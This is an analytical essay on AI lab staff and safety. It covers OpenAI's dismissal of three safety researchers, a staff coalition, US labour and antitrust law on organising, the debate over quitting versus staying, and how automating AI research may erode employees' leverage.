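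Wiblin thought the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and different for each person even though all three lost their jobs at once. This is some evidence for his view, but three people can break three different rules, and an investigation that searches phones and email records is likely to find a violation. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI would have fired other people for the same conduct. Korbak describes disappearing messages as ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. If he is right, many of his colleagues had probably used them too, and the broken rule would not explain why OpenAI chose these three.

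The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, went further in November. He thought the accusations now seemed false, and that OpenAI had most likely been angry about the leak and fired people close to it to make a point. He did not give his evidence, but his explanation accounts for the different reasons and the timing without assuming that managers wanted to punish anyone for worrying about safety. Korbak believes they did, because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

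OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. OpenAI was more specific about Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive it dismissed in January 2026, whom it accused of discrimination. She denies it, so outsiders again have two incompatible accounts and little evidence to choose between them.

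### The effect on colleagues

Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. The lesson for remaining staff, Wang wrote, was that "you could be next, without being told why", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). These are reports of private conversations from people in a dispute with the company, so they cannot show how many employees felt this way.

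Some such effect is likely even if OpenAI was right to fire the researchers. When a company punishes people without explaining which act was wrong, their colleagues have to avoid anything that might have been the reason. Suppose an employee with $6 million in unvested shares thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal. The expected cost to the employee is $120,000, and the benefit goes mostly to other people.

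Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would reduce this uncertainty. But a clear rule may discourage a worried employee as much as uncertainty does. For example, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches its team.

Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and METR was among the assessors it named in November. It is hard to say whether the researchers' letter helped protect that relationship, because OpenAI was already negotiating with assessors and had promised in September to use them.

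### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on 10 September, two days after Coxon's resignation. It had started as an informal project. The Irish Times reported that its stated aims were to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that many people were wondering whether to leave, but encouraged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

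The coalition wants to enforce existing commitments, which is a more modest aim than a general pause and probably easier to agree on, because staff who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that their employer should do what it promised. They can also tell whether they have succeeded, which people who simply want AI to slow down often can't.

By November the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other forms of organisation, according to Alexander, who is sympathetic to it and in contact with organisers. He suggested demands that an employee group could make, such as a deadline for giving independent evaluators the access executives had promised, or disclosure of how much computing power goes to safety research. The second demand would have been useful to OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024, when the Superalignment team reportedly never received the share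 of computing power it had been promised.

Alexander also thinks executives could benefit from such a group. A chief executive who promises to be careful has trouble convincing competitors, because nobody inside the company can enforce the promise. The promise would be more believable if staff would publicly object or stop work when the company broke it.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects American employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no recognised union. Lawyers call this concerted activity. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had broken the law by firing seven workers without a union who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

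Alexander argues that two OpenAI employees could gain the most important union rights by putting up a sign calling themselves a safety union. The company could not fire them for belonging to the group, discussing demands or striking over their working conditions. Unlike a union that had won a majority in a secret ballot, they would have no right to make the company negotiate. But he thinks scarce researchers hardly need that right, because a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best people threatened to leave.

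He is broadly right about concerted activity, but the Act does not protect supervisors. A senior researcher who assigns and directs other people's work may count as one, so the people a company most wants to keep could be the easiest to dismiss lawfully for organising.

Employees also have weaker legal protection if their demand concerns public safety. The law protects action connected to their interests as employees, and the Supreme Court has interpreted that connection fairly broadly. In 1978 it protected workers who distributed leaflets about the minimum wage and a state labour law, but warned that some causes would be too remote from their jobs. Alexander concedes that the law would not cover every AI risk just because human extinction would worsen working conditions. As he understands the law, the harm would have to affect employees' work more than it affected everything else.

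Many safety demands are more closely connected to work. Whistleblower protections and the size of a safety team affect employees directly. Alexander's most promising example is the automation of AI research, which threatens researchers' own jobs. A demand to limit it might attract colleagues who are not worried about catastrophe, and an employee group could reasonably present it as a dispute about job security. A demand to delay a launch because the model might help someone build a biological weapon would be much harder to present this way.

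Staff can strike over that second demand too, but the company can lawfully fire them for it. Alexander thinks it rarely would, because frontier researchers are very hard to replace and the publicity would be terrible. His argument assumes that many people strike at once, and a company unwilling to dismiss fifty researchers might still dismiss three.

Even in a protected strike, the employer can hire permanent replacements, which Alexander describes as a way of firing the strikers afterwards. But strikers who have offered to return can still claim suitable jobs when these open up, which may take a long time. Legal remedies are also slow. The Google workers who complained to the labour board after their dismissal in April 2024 had no publicly reported outcome more than two years later.

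Organising would also not have protected Korbak, Balesni and Wang if OpenAI's accusation was true. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling information, and the Act does not stop a company from dismissing a member of an employee group for a genuine breach of confidentiality. But a group could have asked for the evidence, and its members could have stopped work until they saw it. The law would probably have protected such a strike, because fair discipline is a working condition.

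### Agreements between companies and between workers

Antitrust law makes it risky for competing AI companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to withhold better products can look like a cartel even when its purpose is safety. Workers have more freedom to act together, because Congress largely exempted labour organisations that pursue their members' own interests. Without that exemption, an ordinary strike could count as an illegal conspiracy to restrict the supply of labour.

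Alexander hopes that staff could use this freedom to make agreements their employers cannot. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a looped transformer, and they object. Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. The OpenAI group then asks the Anthropic group whether its members would strike if Anthropic built one. If they say yes, neither company has to worry that the other will build one first, and both can keep the more readable design.

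This would go further than the open letter by Google and OpenAI staff earlier in the year, which showed each company what the other's employees wanted but committed nobody to stop work. But Alexander admits that his example is close to the border of legality. A court might ask whether the demand really concerned working conditions, and whether the two groups were acting for their chief executives. The second question is serious because the Supreme Court held in 1965 that a union can lose its exemption by agreeing with one set of employers to impose terms on others. If Altman privately encouraged his staff to make the deal, that could make it illegal.

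Alexander would welcome a borderline case anyway, because he expects the publicity to help and thinks human-level AI might arrive before the courts rule. Employees should be more cautious, since they would be the defendants.

Confidentiality could be an even larger obstacle, because staff at the two companies would need to know roughly what each was building to agree on which designs to refuse. OpenAI searched the phones of three researchers because it suspected them of revealing such information. The groups could perhaps agree instead on a published standard, such as requiring that people be able to read a model's reasoning, and leave members to check their own company. As Alexander notes, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design that the other two had refused.

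### Should a worried employee quit?

Organising is only useful if enough concerned people stay. In autumn 2026 Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He argued against the view that safety-minded employees should quit whatever their job and however their company compares with others, and that companies should stop even if their competitors continue.

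In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's argument and disputes much of it. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but does not expect one. His fallback is for the most careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, agree to pause among themselves, and use their lead to make one AI safe before anyone else catches up. This becomes harder if their most worried employees leave.

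The first disagreement is over what happens to the work after someone quits. People who favour staying say the company will hire a replacement who is slightly less able and much less worried, so AI will arrive at nearly the same time from a more reckless company. This argument is most convincing for people who work on safety. A researcher who only works on making training faster helps the company by staying, but does little to make it careful unless they also influence decisions. As Alexander says, a single rule for both kinds of employee is therefore hard to defend. However, his comparison between the employee and the replacement leaves out what the employee could do after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, probably changed OpenAI more by refusing to sign its exit agreement than he could have by remaining a researcher there.

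It is unclear how much employees can influence a company from inside. Balesni had unusually good access, including to a board member. OpenAI fired him and said just afterwards that it agreed with his proposals. Shaya Zarkesh's account of Anthropic suggests that a company can also influence its staff, who gradually adopt its reasons for racing.

Employees might achieve more by asking for something less drastic than a permanent stop. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company pause its capability research on its own terms, move people to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. He thinks this avoids Alexander's main objection, because a company that resumes does not give up the race. He also considers it simpler than a promise to pause only if competitors do, which would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions.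 Four weeks after Irving's post, Anthropic announced a similar measure, a delay of pretraining, but did not make it depend on whether others paused.

A resignation can also work as a warning, and Mowshowitz thinks it obvious that people who leave and raise the alarm have an effect. His *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, said about six members of Congress attended a meeting planned with one. Coxon's resignation had gone viral shortly before, but the Hugging Face attack was also in the news, so he does not deserve all the credit.

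Public resignations may lose force as warnings when they become common. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the same period as the three dismissals and admitted that public resignations had "become something of a cliché", according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. His role still made him worth listening to, but a less prominent researcher who resigned that month might have attracted no attention.

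A simple calculation shows why two reasonable people could choose differently. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that one researcher's work inside reduces this by 0.1 percentage points. If the researcher resigned publicly and became famous for it, the resulting regulation would reduce the chance by 2 points. Leaving is then better only if the chance of becoming famous is above 5%:

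0.1 ÷ 2 = 5%

A well-known researcher with a specific story might put that chance at 20%, while someone in their first year might put it at 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

### Complicity

Some people consider this calculation irrelevant. Mowshowitz began by arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He rejected the defence that somebody else would do the work otherwise. Alexander replied in part by comparing researchers to users of frontier AI, who also support the industry. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was confused, because a subscription contributes far less to the danger than a job building the technology.

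Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different moral objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A careful company that races because it trusts itself fails this test, since its competitors trust themselves too. He thinks Alexander's fallback is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic case for winning the race, though much gentler in tone.

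Alexander answered that he wants a mutual pause first, then a pause among the careful companies, and supports racing only if both attempts fail. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and still finds the position deeply distasteful. The disagreement is partly about facts. Alexander estimated the overall chance of disaster at 25%, and thought a very good version of his fallback had at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, staying to help a careful company win achieves very little, so there is almost no benefit to weigh against the moral objection.

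Wiblin wants staff to object loudly inside the companies, and sometimes to quit and speak publicly, while journalists uncover what the companies are doing and outside experts explain why it is wrong. This division of labour is plausible because current staff know what is happening, former staff can speak more freely, and outsiders can't be fired. Wiblin thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount given how little effort people have put into it.

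Only employees who are willing to leave but have not yet done so can use the threat of resigning to press for change. Alexander recommends that anyone thinking of resigning first talk to Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice, because they may be able to demand a change in return for staying. Employees have the most leverage when they would stay if the company met a particular condition and their managers believe they will otherwise leave.

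### When AI does more of the research

This leverage may be temporary. Researchers at frontier companies are trying to automate their own work, and Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that if they succeed, they will lose their leverage before everyone else does. Alexander urges staff to act quickly because AI could begin to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

The best recent evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, although faster progress does not necessarily mean that fewer people are needed. Many forecasters nevertheless moved their predictions earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, Kokotajlo now expects AI's self-improvement to accelerate dramatically in 2027. Mowshowitz takes that possibility seriously, but thinks people have overreacted to the report and should also prepare for a fairly normal 2029.

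Faster research weakens staff's leverage in two ways. In the first worked example, forty researchers, each with a 0.5 chance of leaving, could stop a launch that would cost $300 million to delay, because the expected loss from their departures was $400 million. If AI could do enough of their work to cut the cost of replacing each one from $20 million to $8 million, that loss would fall to $160 million and the company would launch. A delay would also sacrifice more progress. At 1.9 times the earlier speed, a company that stops for six weeks loses about as much progress as it would previously have lost in eleven weeks.

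Automation might instead make the remaining researchers more important. If AI does everything except the few tasks that require the best human judgement, the project depends on the people who do those tasks. Suppose only ten of the forty are still needed, but each would cost $80 million to replace. With the same 0.5 chance of leaving, the expected loss is $400 million again, so the company waits. A group of ten can also coordinate more easily than forty.

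METR's findings are consistent with this possibility. Anthropic's staff thought they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the 1.9-fold acceleration in progress. They may have overestimated. But if they were even roughly right, something else was holding the research back, perhaps a shortage of computing power or of good human decisions. Only a shortage of human decisions would strengthen the remaining staff's position. Safety researchers might be harder to replace than most, since Mowshowitz also reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. However, a company in a hurry may not mind if its safety research slows.

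Ten people are also easier to pay off. The company could offer each of them $10 million to stay, for a total of $100 million. If that reduced the chance of leaving to 0.1, the expected loss from departures would fall to $80 million, and the company would launch at an expected cost of $180 million. The ten would probably be senior, well paid and close to management, so they might not share the concerns of the thirty who were no longer needed.

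A company that expects to need fewer researchers next year has a reason to negotiate slowly. It could form a committee, agree with the staff's aims and promise details later, while their departure became less damaging each month. Employees who want a lasting concession would therefore do better to ask for one with a deadline, as Alexander suggests for evaluators' access, and to decide beforehand what they will do if the company misses it.
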